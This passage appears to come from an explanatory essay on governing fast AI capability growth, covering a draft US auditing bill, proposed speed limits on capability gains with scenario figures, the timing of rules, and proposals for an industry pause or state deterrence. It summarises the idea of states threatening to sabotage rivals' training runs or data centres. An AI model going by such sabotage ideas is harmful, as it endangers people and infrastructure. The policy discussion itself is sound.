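A draft US bill of June 2026 took a similar approach to outside checks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that it would require developers of the most advanced AI to hire licensed auditors, who would judge both whether a company followed its own rules and whether its precautions were adequate. The draft wouldn't force companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, though a congressional aide said the final bill would.

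Ord mentions speed limits on how much capability may grow per month. In the scenario, if a government required at least three months between models during stage 3, ability after two years would be 9.5 instead of 91. The rule would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since those help build the next model.

The timing of a rule matters as much as its content. Suppose officials decide to act when a cycle first takes less than three months, which happens about 13 months into stage 3. If they then need six months to put a rule into force, ability rises from 3.1 to about 14 in that time. A rule prepared in stage 2 could take effect immediately.

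The user, who had complete control in stage 1, has hardly any by this point. If the biologist cancels her subscription, the company loses only one customer. The company can stop the process most easily because it runs the training, but it also has the most to lose if a rival carries on. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would deal with that problem if rivals could check that everyone complied.

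Other countries could also intervene without an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten rivals' AI projects with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They think such threats could deter reckless attempts to get ahead, as nuclear weapons deter attacks. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, in case deterrence fails.
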